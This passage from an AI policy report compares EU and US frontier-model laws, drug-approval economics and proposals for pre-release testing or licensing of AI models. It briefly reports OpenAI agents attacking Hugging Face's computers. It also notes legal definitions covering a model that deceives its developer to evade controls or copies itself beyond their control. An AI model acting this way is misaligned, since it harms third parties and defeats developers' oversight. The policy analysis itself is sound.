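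Open-source models get a partial exemption. A developer that publishes the weights under a free licence that lets anyone use, change and share them need not supply the technical documentation or the information for companies building on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that it also does not cover developers who make money from the model.

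Qiu and colleagues use game theory to study how such an exemption affects developers. In their model, a developer chooses how open to make its AI model, and a specialist firm then adapts it. Greater openness makes adaptation cheaper for the specialist but reduces what the developer can charge. The developer pays an extra cost if its model is less open than the regulator requires for the exemption. Suppose a developer would earn 10 by staying fairly closed and 7 by opening up just enough to qualify. It would stay closed if the extra cost were 2, because it would still keep 8, but it would open up if the extra cost were 4, because staying closed would leave it with only 6.

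Without regulation, developers of better models usually keep them more closed, because they can sell access without needing outsiders to improve the models. An exemption would have to be worth more to persuade these developers to open their models. The AI Act withdraws its exemption for open models once a model poses systemic risk, so it may encourage the release of weaker models but gives Meta no incentive to publish its best one.

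In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) opposes all exemptions for open models except a narrow one for non-commercial research. Atkinson, a former lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes open models, argues that open models can cause the same harms as closed ones and that there is little evidence that they reduce the market power of large firms. He is right that exempting open models is not the same as exempting small firms, because Meta and Google also release open models. But the exemption mainly frees developers from documentation requirements, so removing it would do little to stop a terrorist from misusing a model.

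Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order them off the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026 the Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge how strictly it will use them.

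### Three developers under the same laws

A start-up with revenue of $2 million fine-tunes an open model for law firms, using 10²² FLOP. The original model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, the fine-tuning costs about $14,000. The start-up would have to use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, costing about $28 million, before the EU treated it as the provider of a new model. Its computing use is also far below the American threshold, which under SB 53 applies to the computing power the developer itself has used.

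A laboratory with $80 million in revenue trains an open-weight model from scratch with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company with $10 billion in revenue trains a closed model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| | American state laws | EU duties as a model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up that fine-tunes an open model | None | None |
| Open-weight laboratory, $80 million revenue | None | All systemic-risk duties, with no open-source exemption |
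| Closed developer, $10 billion revenue | Framework, model reports, incident reports, registration and fees; yearly audit from 2028 | All systemic-risk duties |

The open-weight laboratory is the hard case because the EU would require it to test for and reduce the same kinds of risk as a company 125 times its size. The maximum fine is at least €15 million, so the laboratory could be fined about a fifth of its annual revenue, while the large company could be fined 3%. The Commission would probably not fine a small laboratory that much, but the laboratory's investors have to consider the possibility.

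If the laboratory's next model used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would become a frontier developer in the United States as well. It would have to provide short model reports and incident reports and be honest in its statements about risk, but it would not need a framework or an audit. This two-tier design burdens a growing competitor much less than a single threshold would.

### What compliance costs, and whether anyone has withheld a model

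The best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost concerns its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, not its duties on general-purpose models. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, whose donors include large technology companies, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. It calculated that a business with revenue of €10 million might pay up to €400,000 for a single high-risk system. Researchers who had produced the underlying figures for the Commission replied that most of the €400,000 was for a quality-management system, which many businesses already have. They also had an interest, since the Commission was proposing the law.

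For frontier developers, the extra cost is probably modest, because the largest were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. A large developer that hired ten more people at $400,000 each and paid an auditor $2 million would spend $6 million. That is 0.06% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion and 1.2% for one that has just passed $500 million. This excludes safeguards that a developer adds because of the law, which could cost much more but would also provide most of the safety benefit.

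Evidence that safety laws have kept models off the market is weak. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a forthcoming image-and-text model in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. The AI Act's duties on such models did not apply until a year later, and Meta's dispute with regulators was mainly about training on Europeans' personal data, which the GDPR governs. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic continued to release frontier models after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results.

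Although large companies stayed in the market, the laws may have deterred smaller laboratories from training larger models, much as German developers abandoned apps after the GDPR. One sign of this would be an unusually large number of models trained with slightly less compute than the thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States and 10²⁵ in Europe.

### Can a threshold keep up?

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 becomes more serious as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer in 2028 will need only about 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model that took 10²⁶ in 2026. The later developer could have no duties in California, although its model would be just as dangerous. A developer can also distil a strong model into a smaller one. New York's original act covered some distilled models, but the amended version defines frontier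 models by computing power alone.

Thresholds can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, more small laboratories can afford to train models with 10²⁶ FLOP, even though those models may be well behind the frontier by then. The $500 million revenue test protects small laboratories from the heaviest duties, but it also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and has nothing to sell yet. Anthropic's draft federal bill would close that gap by also covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

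SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and may require further legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. According to Inside Global Tech, SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold from the start of 2027, but not the $100 million threshold. This would have allowed faster changes, but developers would have found it harder to predict which rules would apply to a model they were about to train.

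Small firms may also take on duties through their contracts with large developers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, a company that only uses or builds on other firms' models is not a frontier developer. But a large developer that must report incidents within 72 hours has reason to make its business customers report them sooner, and one that must limit catastrophic misuse may ask those customers to log what their own users do. A start-up would then bear some of the cost of a law that exempts it. The way European websites treated small vendors under the GDPR makes this plausible. The AI Act partly offsets this burden by requiring model providers to give downstream companies the information they need.

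### Complying on paper

Large developers may satisfy these laws without becoming safer. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and calls this one submission for the law and another "for real". One innocent explanation is that SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a careful lawyer would put only what the statute requires into the legal document.

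However, the law discourages demanding frameworks, because a developer that promises more in its framework exposes itself to more penalties. The duty to follow the framework does not cover promises made in a separate document. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Even if that promise had been part of the legal framework, the company would only have had to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

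Illinois's audits will make it harder for developers to ignore their frameworks, but will not necessarily improve the frameworks. The auditor checks compliance with the act and the developer's internal controls, and similar checks on management had no discernible effect on the chemical industry's emissions. One advantage of the Illinois audits is that the public can read redacted versions and the attorney general can act on them. The audits would be even more valuable if the state set minimum standards for what a framework must achieve.

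Another limit is that it can be unclear whether an incident must be reported, as with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. SB 53 requires a report when loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury, or when a catastrophic risk results in harm. OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers, but there is no indication that they injured anyone or caused $1 billion in damage. A report is also required if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute almost every part of that definition. New York's law has a shorter deadline but the same definition, so it would not have removed the doubt.

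Requiring only large developers to report less serious incidents would give regulators more information about near misses at little cost to small firms. California's first public summary of incident reports is due in January 2027 and will contain only anonymous, combined information, so outsiders will have difficulty telling from it whether the law has prevented anything.

### Whether federal law should override the states

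The Trump administration wants federal law to override many state AI laws. An executive order directs agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

Supporters of pre-emption often cite the costs to small firms. If 50 states each passed a law that cost $100,000 to follow, the total would be $5 million, which is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 50% for one with $10 million. But under the three frontier laws, the smaller company would pay nothing unless it trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and even then it would be exempt from the framework and audit requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would save the most if Congress overrode these laws.

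Even their savings might be small. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws are similar enough to amount to a de facto national standard. A developer can use much the same framework in each state and work to the 72-hour deadline everywhere. To limit duplication, California and New York can also accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, and California and Illinois prevent their cities from adding frontier AI rules.

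The argument about small firms is stronger for state laws that regulate particular uses of AI. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Another bill, AB 1018, would require developers to hire outside auditors for systems used to make important decisions about people. A start-up may have to comply with laws like these even if it never trains a frontier model, and if every state writes a different one, it has to keep track of them all.

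Zvi would accept federal pre-emption for ordinary matters such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety, but not for frontier models. That would give small firms most of the relief they could expect from pre-emption while leaving the states' frontier laws in place. Amodei similarly wants any federal safety law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, even though Anthropic would have to comply with every stricter state law. A broad override of the frontier laws would be easier to defend if Congress replaced them with duties at least as strong. Otherwise, it would save the largest developers some money and barely help start-ups.

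## Drug approval and who could afford it after 1962

Since 1962, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to find a new drug both safe and effective before a company may sell it in the United States. None of the AI laws described so far requires a developer to get official permission before releasing a model. Economists have been measuring the effects of the drug rule for more than 50 years, so drug approval offers the best evidence on how licensing affects innovation and small firms.

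### What Congress added in 1962

Before 1962, drug makers needed clearance only for safety. Under a 1938 law, a company applied to the FDA and could start selling the drug if the agency did not object within 60 days, or 180 days if it extended the review.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, traces the stricter 1962 law, whose main new requirement was proof that a drug works, to Senate hearings that Estes Kefauver began in 1959. Critics there said that companies were patenting minor variants of existing drugs and using exaggerated claims to sell them at high prices. Congress would probably not have acted on this complaint without the fear caused by thalidomide, which had led to birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, although some American doctors had received it for experimental use.

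The 1962 amendments also removed the FDA's deadline and gave the agency control over human trials. A company now starts with laboratory and animal tests, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for testing the drug on people. The agency can stop or change the human trials at any point. These trials usually have three phases: a small one to find a safe dose, a larger one to look for signs that the drug works, and then large trials that compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company submits all the evidence in a new drug application. FDA scientists review it, sometimes with advice from outside experts, and either approve the drug for particular uses or tell the company what is missing. The company may advertise the drug only for the approved uses.

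The average review took seven months before the amendments and 27 months from 1967, according to admittedly crude figures in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978).

### How much of the decline the law caused

From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16.1. To estimate how much of the fall the amendments caused, Peltzman built a statistical model on data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors, and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 under the old law, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

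However, the decline had begun before the law changed. Drug introductions peaked at 63 in 1959 and fell to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman attributed that drop to changes in demand, and his model predicted a recovery that never came. But he built the model on only 15 yearly observations, which is a weak basis for forecasting the next eight years.

A bigger problem, as Grabowski and colleagues point out, is that the model leaves out everything that might have made drugs harder to discover or develop. Companies may have used up the easiest research opportunities in the 1950s. Thalidomide made doctors and companies more cautious, and safety tests were becoming more elaborate anyway. The FDA's commissioner argued that the number of new drugs was also falling in England, France and Germany, so American regulation could not be the main cause.

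Grabowski and colleagues tested this argument by comparing the United States with Britain. In 1963 Britain began reviewing drugs for safety before sale, but it did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. British companies faced the same shortage of research opportunities, and thalidomide had affected Britain directly. For each country, the researchers divided the number of new drugs discovered and introduced there by research spending about five years earlier.

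| New drugs per $1 million of research (1963 dollars) | 1960–61 | 1962–66 | 1966–70 | 1970–74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.232 | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Britain | 0.408 | 0.232 | 0.144 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s, research productivity had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. If American productivity had fallen only in proportion to Britain's, it would have been about 0.082 in 1966–70, roughly twice the actual figure. The researchers' more detailed estimates were similar. They concluded that the amendments had multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase.

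The commissioner was therefore partly right. Research became less productive in both countries, but productivity fell much faster in the country with the stricter law. British productivity also fell sharply in the early 1970s, when Britain tightened its own rules.

The comparison includes only two years of British data from before 1962, and anything else that harmed only American research would look like an effect of the amendments. But many British companies developed drugs with American customers in mind, so the amendments probably reduced British productivity too, which would make the estimate of their effect too low.

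### Whether the missing drugs were worth having

The drop in new drugs would not have hurt patients if the missing drugs did not work. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors before 1962, they would have stopped prescribing the useless drugs after a few years' experience. But drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 averaged 8.3% of the market for their type of treatment both one year and four years after launch. He concluded that the amendments prevented little waste and kept many useful drugs off the market. He estimated that patients' net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

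This reasoning relies heavily on doctors' experience. Many patients recover without treatment, which can make a useless drug look effective, so researchers run trials with placebos.

Peltzman also checked his conclusion against evaluations by the American Medical Association. He classed eight (10%) of the 80 evaluated drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or unproven, compared with two (about 2%) of the 94 from 1964–70. He thought the money at stake was small. He also found that drugs the association rated poorly had lost an average of 12.9% of their market share each year, so doctors did learn something. The numbers of drugs are small, but the drop supports the amendments more than Peltzman's conclusion suggests.

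A later review gave stronger evidence of worthless products. It covered drugs that the FDA had cleared before 1962 on safety alone, and by 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman's check covered only drugs with new active ingredients, but the review also covered combinations of older ingredients, which the medical association had criticised extensively. Much of the waste may therefore have been in products he did not count. His estimate also excludes any improvement in safety, which he discussed in a separate study.

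### Which firms could afford approval

Licensing made drug development riskier as well as more expensive, and large firms can spread risk more easily. About one in three compounds tested on people became a product in the 1950s, but fewer than one in ten did by the 1970s. If each compound has a one in ten chance of success, a firm with a single compound has a 90% chance of ending up without a product, while a firm with 20 unrelated compounds has a 12% chance.

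Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, estimated how FDA rules affected American firms with research budgets of different sizes, again using British productivity trends for comparison. The smaller firms suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest apparently gained overall, because they sold more as competition weakened. This result fits Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs, but it does not show that large firms asked for the amendments or that the amendments were bad for patients.

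Firms also concentrated on larger markets. The average market that an important new drug entered accounted for 1.8% of all prescriptions before the amendments and 3.5% afterwards. A company has to pay for trials no matter how many people will take the drug, so people with less common illnesses may have lost the most.

Evidence from medical devices points to a different disadvantage, being the first to seek approval. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that, in American approvals from 1977 to 2007, the first firm to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited 34% (7.2 months) longer than the next firm. Stern estimated that this delay cost $6.7 million, on top of an average of $94 million to bring such a device to market, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study: Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage due to FDA regs*.

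The FDA's unfamiliarity with new technology explains little of the delay. *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern 2014), which contains an earlier version of the research, gives the example of implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA approved the first one in 1984. When it put later designs in a new product category, the first device in that category still took longer to approve, even though the agency already understood the technology.

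Uncertainty about what an application should contain seems to matter more. Later applicants were approved faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. Without guidelines, the first firm pays to find out what the agency requires, and its competitors benefit. Firms short of money were less likely to go first. Drugs do not show the same pattern. Stern cites a study in which the second drug in a market took about a week longer to approve than the first.

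An agency can also reduce the burden by easing its rules when a product proves less dangerous than it feared. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compared types of device that the FDA had moved to a less demanding category with similar types that it had not moved. When the FDA moved moderate-risk devices, such as some contact lenses, out of the strictest category, the number of new entrants rose tenfold and patent filings tripled. Small and inexperienced firms increased their innovation the most. Serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not rise significantly.

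When the FDA moved low-risk devices to its least regulated category, harmful incidents became less common, possibly because makers lost some legal protection that FDA clearance had given them. These results support relaxing rules for products with a safety record. They are much less informative about a new technology, because the FDA chose established devices whose risks it already knew.

### How approval can help a newcomer

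Licensing can also help new firms, because customers may trust official approval more than an unfamiliar company. Rogers attributes this view to the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues, who argue that public confidence in new products encourages firms to enter the market.

Suppose a hospital would pay $100 for a treatment that works and nothing for one that does not. It believes that 90% of an established company's treatments work but only 50% of a newcomer's, so it will pay $90 for the established company's treatment and $50 for the newcomer's. If a reliable agency approves both, the hospital will pay $100 for either, so approval is worth $10 per sale to the established company and $50 to the newcomer. A newcomer with a good treatment therefore benefits if approval costs it less than $50 per treatment sold and it can raise the money before it has sold anything.

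Peltzman acknowledged that independent certification could increase demand for new drugs, but found no increase. New drugs from 1964–69 held an average of 3.9% of their markets after a year, less than half the earlier figure. But thalidomide had damaged confidence in new drugs at about the same time, so without the amendments, doctors and patients might have become even more reluctant to try them.

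Carpenter's argument also depends on how the agency treats newcomers. An agency trying to be fair may still decide faster on a large firm's drug, because it knows the firm from earlier applications and more patients want the drug. Faster approval for large firms is therefore not proof of regulatory capture, although small firms wait longer whether or not capture is the cause.

### How the Hatch-Waxman Act let generic makers in

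For drugs first approved after 1962, the amendments created a barrier to competition that did little for safety. When a patent expired, a company that wanted to sell a generic, a cheaper copy of the drug, usually had to provide its own evidence that the drug was safe and effective. It could not rely on the evidence the original maker had already given the FDA. Many drugs therefore faced no competition even after their patents expired.

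Congress changed this in 1984 with the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act, usually called the Hatch-Waxman Act. A generic maker now has to show that its product contains the same active ingredient in the same strength and form, and that the body absorbs it in much the same way. It can often test absorption in a few dozen healthy volunteers. For safety and efficacy, it relies on the original maker's trials, which may have involved thousands of patients.

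In return, the act lets makers of original drugs extend a patent by up to five years to make up for time spent on trials and FDA review. It also bars generic makers from applying to copy a drug with a new active ingredient for a period, usually five years. The first generic maker to challenge a patent gets 180 days without competition from other generics, which is meant to encourage challenges to weak patents.

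Generics rose from 19% of American prescriptions in 1984 to 43% in 1996, according to the Congressional Budget Office. State laws that let pharmacists substitute generics also contributed to the rise. Some established firms paid generic makers to delay their products, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such payments could violate antitrust law.

*Peltzman Revisited* finds that after Congress renewed the FDA's generic-drug programme in 2017 and barriers to entry fell, more generic makers entered the market and prices dropped. The paper's model implies that easier entry for generics discourages some innovation, but that consumers gain more from the competition than they lose.

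The Hatch-Waxman Act shows that a legislature can open a licensed market to new firms without lowering the safety standard. But it helped firms that copy drugs, while a small company with a new drug still had to pay for full trials.

### What differs for AI models

An "FDA for AI", which some people have called for, would lack the clear outcomes that drug reviewers can measure. A trial can show whether a drug lowers blood pressure more than a placebo in a defined group of patients. A general AI model has many uses, and the harm officials fear may require a skilled criminal, who would be unlikely to take part in a trial. Nobody has established how much help with an attack should be enough to block a model's release. Stern's results suggest that this uncertainty would put the first developer with a new kind of system at a disadvantage until an agency published its criteria.

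Customers are also less likely to correct a regulator's mistakes with AI than with drugs. A doctor may notice that a drug is not helping patients and stop prescribing it, but much of the harm from AI falls on people who are not customers. Peltzman's argument that buyers soon abandon bad products is therefore weaker for AI, which makes independent testing more valuable.

The speed of AI development is the hardest difference to accommodate. OpenAI replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6.2 in a few months. A 27-month review would take longer than many model generations last, and even the seven-month reviews of the 1950s could leave a model outdated before it was approved. An agency could save time by reviewing only what had changed since the last approved version, but this would favour developers that already had an approved model.

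The FDA can have a dangerous drug withdrawn from pharmacies, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so testing before release is more important for open models. The generic-drug solution is also harder to apply to them. A generic maker can rely on earlier trials because its product delivers the same substance, whereas fine-tuning can remove the refusal training that made a model safe enough to approve. The new version would need at least some tests of its own, and small developers could keep adapting open models only if those tests were cheap.

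## Proposals to test or license AI models before release

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a licensing system similar to drug approval to a Senate subcommittee. A new federal agency would license the development of AI above a certain level of capability, and take the licence away from any company that broke its safety standards. He also wanted outside audits and tests of whether models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves beyond their developers' control.

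Many critics focused on who would get the licences. Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, used Yandle's term "bootleggers" for AI executives, who he said would profit if the government protected them from start-ups and open-source developers. IBM's witness at the hearing opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular risky uses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted that licensing could work, because training was getting cheaper and more people would soon be able to do it without permission. They also warned that if everyone depended on a few licensed models, one flaw could affect them all.

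Altman and two colleagues soon answered part of this criticism by proposing to exempt projects below a high capability threshold, including open-source ones, from licensing. But in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

In October 2023 President Biden took a milder approach, ordering developers to report the results of safety tests on their largest models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A small federal testing centre remains in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and tests models that developers volunteer.

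### The executive order of June 2026

The Trump administration became more interested in testing after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm in 2026. An early draft of an executive order gave officials 90 days to review a model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). The version he signed on 2 June allows 30 days for review.

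Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer select those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

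King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* places the 30-day period before public release. In the order's text, the period comes earlier, before trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait considerably longer than a month.

No developer has to take part, and the order expressly gives officials no authority to create a mandatory licence. The White House said it was not overseeing AI models, because oversight would chill free speech and innovation. If a test goes badly, the order gives nobody the power to stop the release. The order also leaves out biological weapons and a model's tendency to escape control. Because the threshold is classified, a small developer may struggle to predict whether its next model will cross it. The developer can ask the government, but may have no employees with the security clearance to discuss the answer.

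### Hassabis's standards body and Amodei's federal agency

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, published a more ambitious plan on 14 July, titled *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes an American standards body that the industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Models that scored lower, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

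Developers would at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This second step, which Hassabis calls "formalisation", is licensing. The body would test for hacking, biological threats and signs of deception, and would update the tests perhaps every quarter. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, which they could hardly arrange themselves without risking an antitrust suit.

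Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) lists an unusual range of people who welcomed the idea, including Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive. Citing Bloomberg, Kahn adds that the White House was considering a similar body that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design and that would sit under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The September accord did not create such a body.

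Amodei wants the government to decide from the start. In June, Anthropic proposed a law that would require outside testing and let an agency block a model or order its withdrawal. The bill would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also meet a revenue or research-spending threshold, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic proposes reviewing the thresholds every year and eventually replacing the compute threshold with a measure of capability.

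In November Amodei set out five principles for legislation. The details below come from Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

1. Risk assessment: a developer examines the risks when it starts to train a frontier model and when it starts to use the model internally, as well as before release. It must disclose serious incidents.
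2. Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed third parties test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's.
4. A speed limit: a developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Safety work is exempt, and a qualified agency can extend the wait.
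5. Pacing: regulators hold back models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power and suggests that an agency such as CAISI could set the thresholds, but he gives no values.

Amodei's plan covers what a company does with a model before release, which Hassabis's review largely does not cover. This matters because the attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI was still testing.

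The FRONTIER Act, the main bill in Congress, relies more on audits than on approval. It would require model reports, risk plans and incident reports, with duties that grow with the developer's size. The Commerce Department would license independent organisations to assess developers. Developers would not need permission to release a model but, according to WLRN, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

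| | June 2026 order | Hassabis | Anthropic and Amodei | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what it covers | Models with advanced hacking abilities | Models above benchmark scores | Large developers, by compute and by revenue or spending | Frontier developers, with duties graded by size |
| Who examines the model or developer | Federal agencies | Industry-funded body, with federal laboratories | Federal agencies or licensed third parties | Licensed independent organisations |
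| Is it compulsory? | No | Not at first | Yes | Yes |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody | The standards body, once its tests are compulsory | A federal agency | Commerce secretary, in an emergency |

### How FINRA works

Hassabis's proposal is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. Two older self-regulators merged to form it in 2007. SiliconANGLE describes it as a non-profit funded by the firms it regulates and supervised by the SEC. A firm that wants to sell securities to the public generally has to join, so, unlike a small chemical company in Responsible Care, it cannot avoid the rules by leaving.

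FINRA reserves some seats on its board for firms of different sizes. Firms with up to 150 registered staff elect three governors, those with 151 to 499 elect one, and those with 500 or more elect three. A few other seats go to particular parts of the industry, and governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it. Small firms therefore elect as many governors as large firms do, although there are far more small firms.

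FINRA can fine or suspend brokers, bar them from the business and expel firms. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI standards body that could keep a model off the market would probably face the same legal challenge, so it would need a government agency able to review its decisions quickly. The SEC has long overseen FINRA but has little experience judging whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

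Critics say that FINRA is too gentle with large firms. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, described large brokerages that find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than proper compliance. If compliance costs $10 million a year and neglecting it leads to a $15 million fine every three years, a firm saves $5 million a year by paying the fines. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that in the first year FINRA had the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labeled none. SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. It advises on lawsuits against brokers, so it has some interest in finding fault, but it based the count on public records.

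The number of FINRA member firms fell from about 5,000 in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023, and most of the firms that disappeared were small. Some brokers blame the cost of FINRA's rules. But the financial crisis, lower commissions and mergers would also have reduced the number of firms, and the number of individual brokers fell much less. Many brokers also became investment advisers, who are regulated by the SEC or the states instead of FINRA. They may have wanted to escape FINRA's costs, or customers may have come to prefer paying a fee for advice over a commission on each trade.

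Comparing small brokers with financial firms of similar size that FINRA does not regulate could separate these explanations. Even a clear answer would help little with frontier models, because the standards body would supervise perhaps a dozen developers, few of them small. FINRA's record of disciplining firms is more relevant, because a body that depended on fees from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would risk more by angering one of them than FINRA does by angering a single bank.

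### The case against approval

Sacks's comparison with the offices where drivers queue for licences is partly about speed and partly about officials' incentives. The public will blame an official who approves a model that causes a disaster, but few people will notice if the official delays a useful one, so officials have reason to wait and ask for more tests. Sacks also fears that they would control what models can say, which makes him trust them even less.

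Even so, he saw merit in Hassabis's plan and preferred it to direct government regulation, according to Kahn. That preference fits his distrust of officials but is hard to reconcile with his concern for newcomers, because established developers would have more influence over a body they paid for than over a federal agency.

Hassabis's plan gives some support to FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's warning about a "moat". Frontier developers would help design the first tests, because they know most about how their models fail, and the testing body would build its own secret tests later. A company that had helped design the tests would know how to prepare for them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's plan in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that regulating laboratories with large legal teams lets them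 write the rules and shut out competitors. He also points out that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but not aligning the officials who would control it.

Recent leadership changes at CAISI strengthen this last objection. Chris Fall resigned as director in July after about three months. The administration had earlier replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. An agency that changes directors this often will struggle to keep expert staff. If the White House can reject a director over a former employer, developers may also doubt that it will let the agency judge their models impartially.

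Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept the FINRA model in principle but think it could fail if it is designed badly. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, they identify five problems.

The most familiar concern is independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own products, and the agencies rated many bad ones highly. FINRA's majority of outside governors is supposed to prevent such conflicts, but those governors can acquire conflicts over time. The article therefore recommends splitting the work. Only money from outside the industry would fund decisions about what counts as safe. AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment,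 and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations.

An evaluator with early access to every frontier model would face a security problem that FINRA never had, because it would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies and some of its findings would be secret. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose letting a small group with security clearance use government intelligence to improve the tests, but they would not let the government write them. They also propose deciding in advance which results to publish, which to give only to the developer and which to classify.

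Evaluators also lack guaranteed access, because companies now grant it one release at a time under non-disclosure agreements. The article proposes putting several years of funding and access in one contract, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. Because allied governments may not trust a body that American companies pay for, the body would reserve seats for those governments and for public-interest groups.

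The hardest problem is that nobody has a settled way to test how dangerous a frontier model is. The article recommends certifying a developer's processes and continuously monitoring its systems, since a test result can become outdated as soon as a system changes. Monitoring seems sensible, but the chemical industry's experience with certifying processes is discouraging. A standards body would need to measure what models do as well as how companies are organised.

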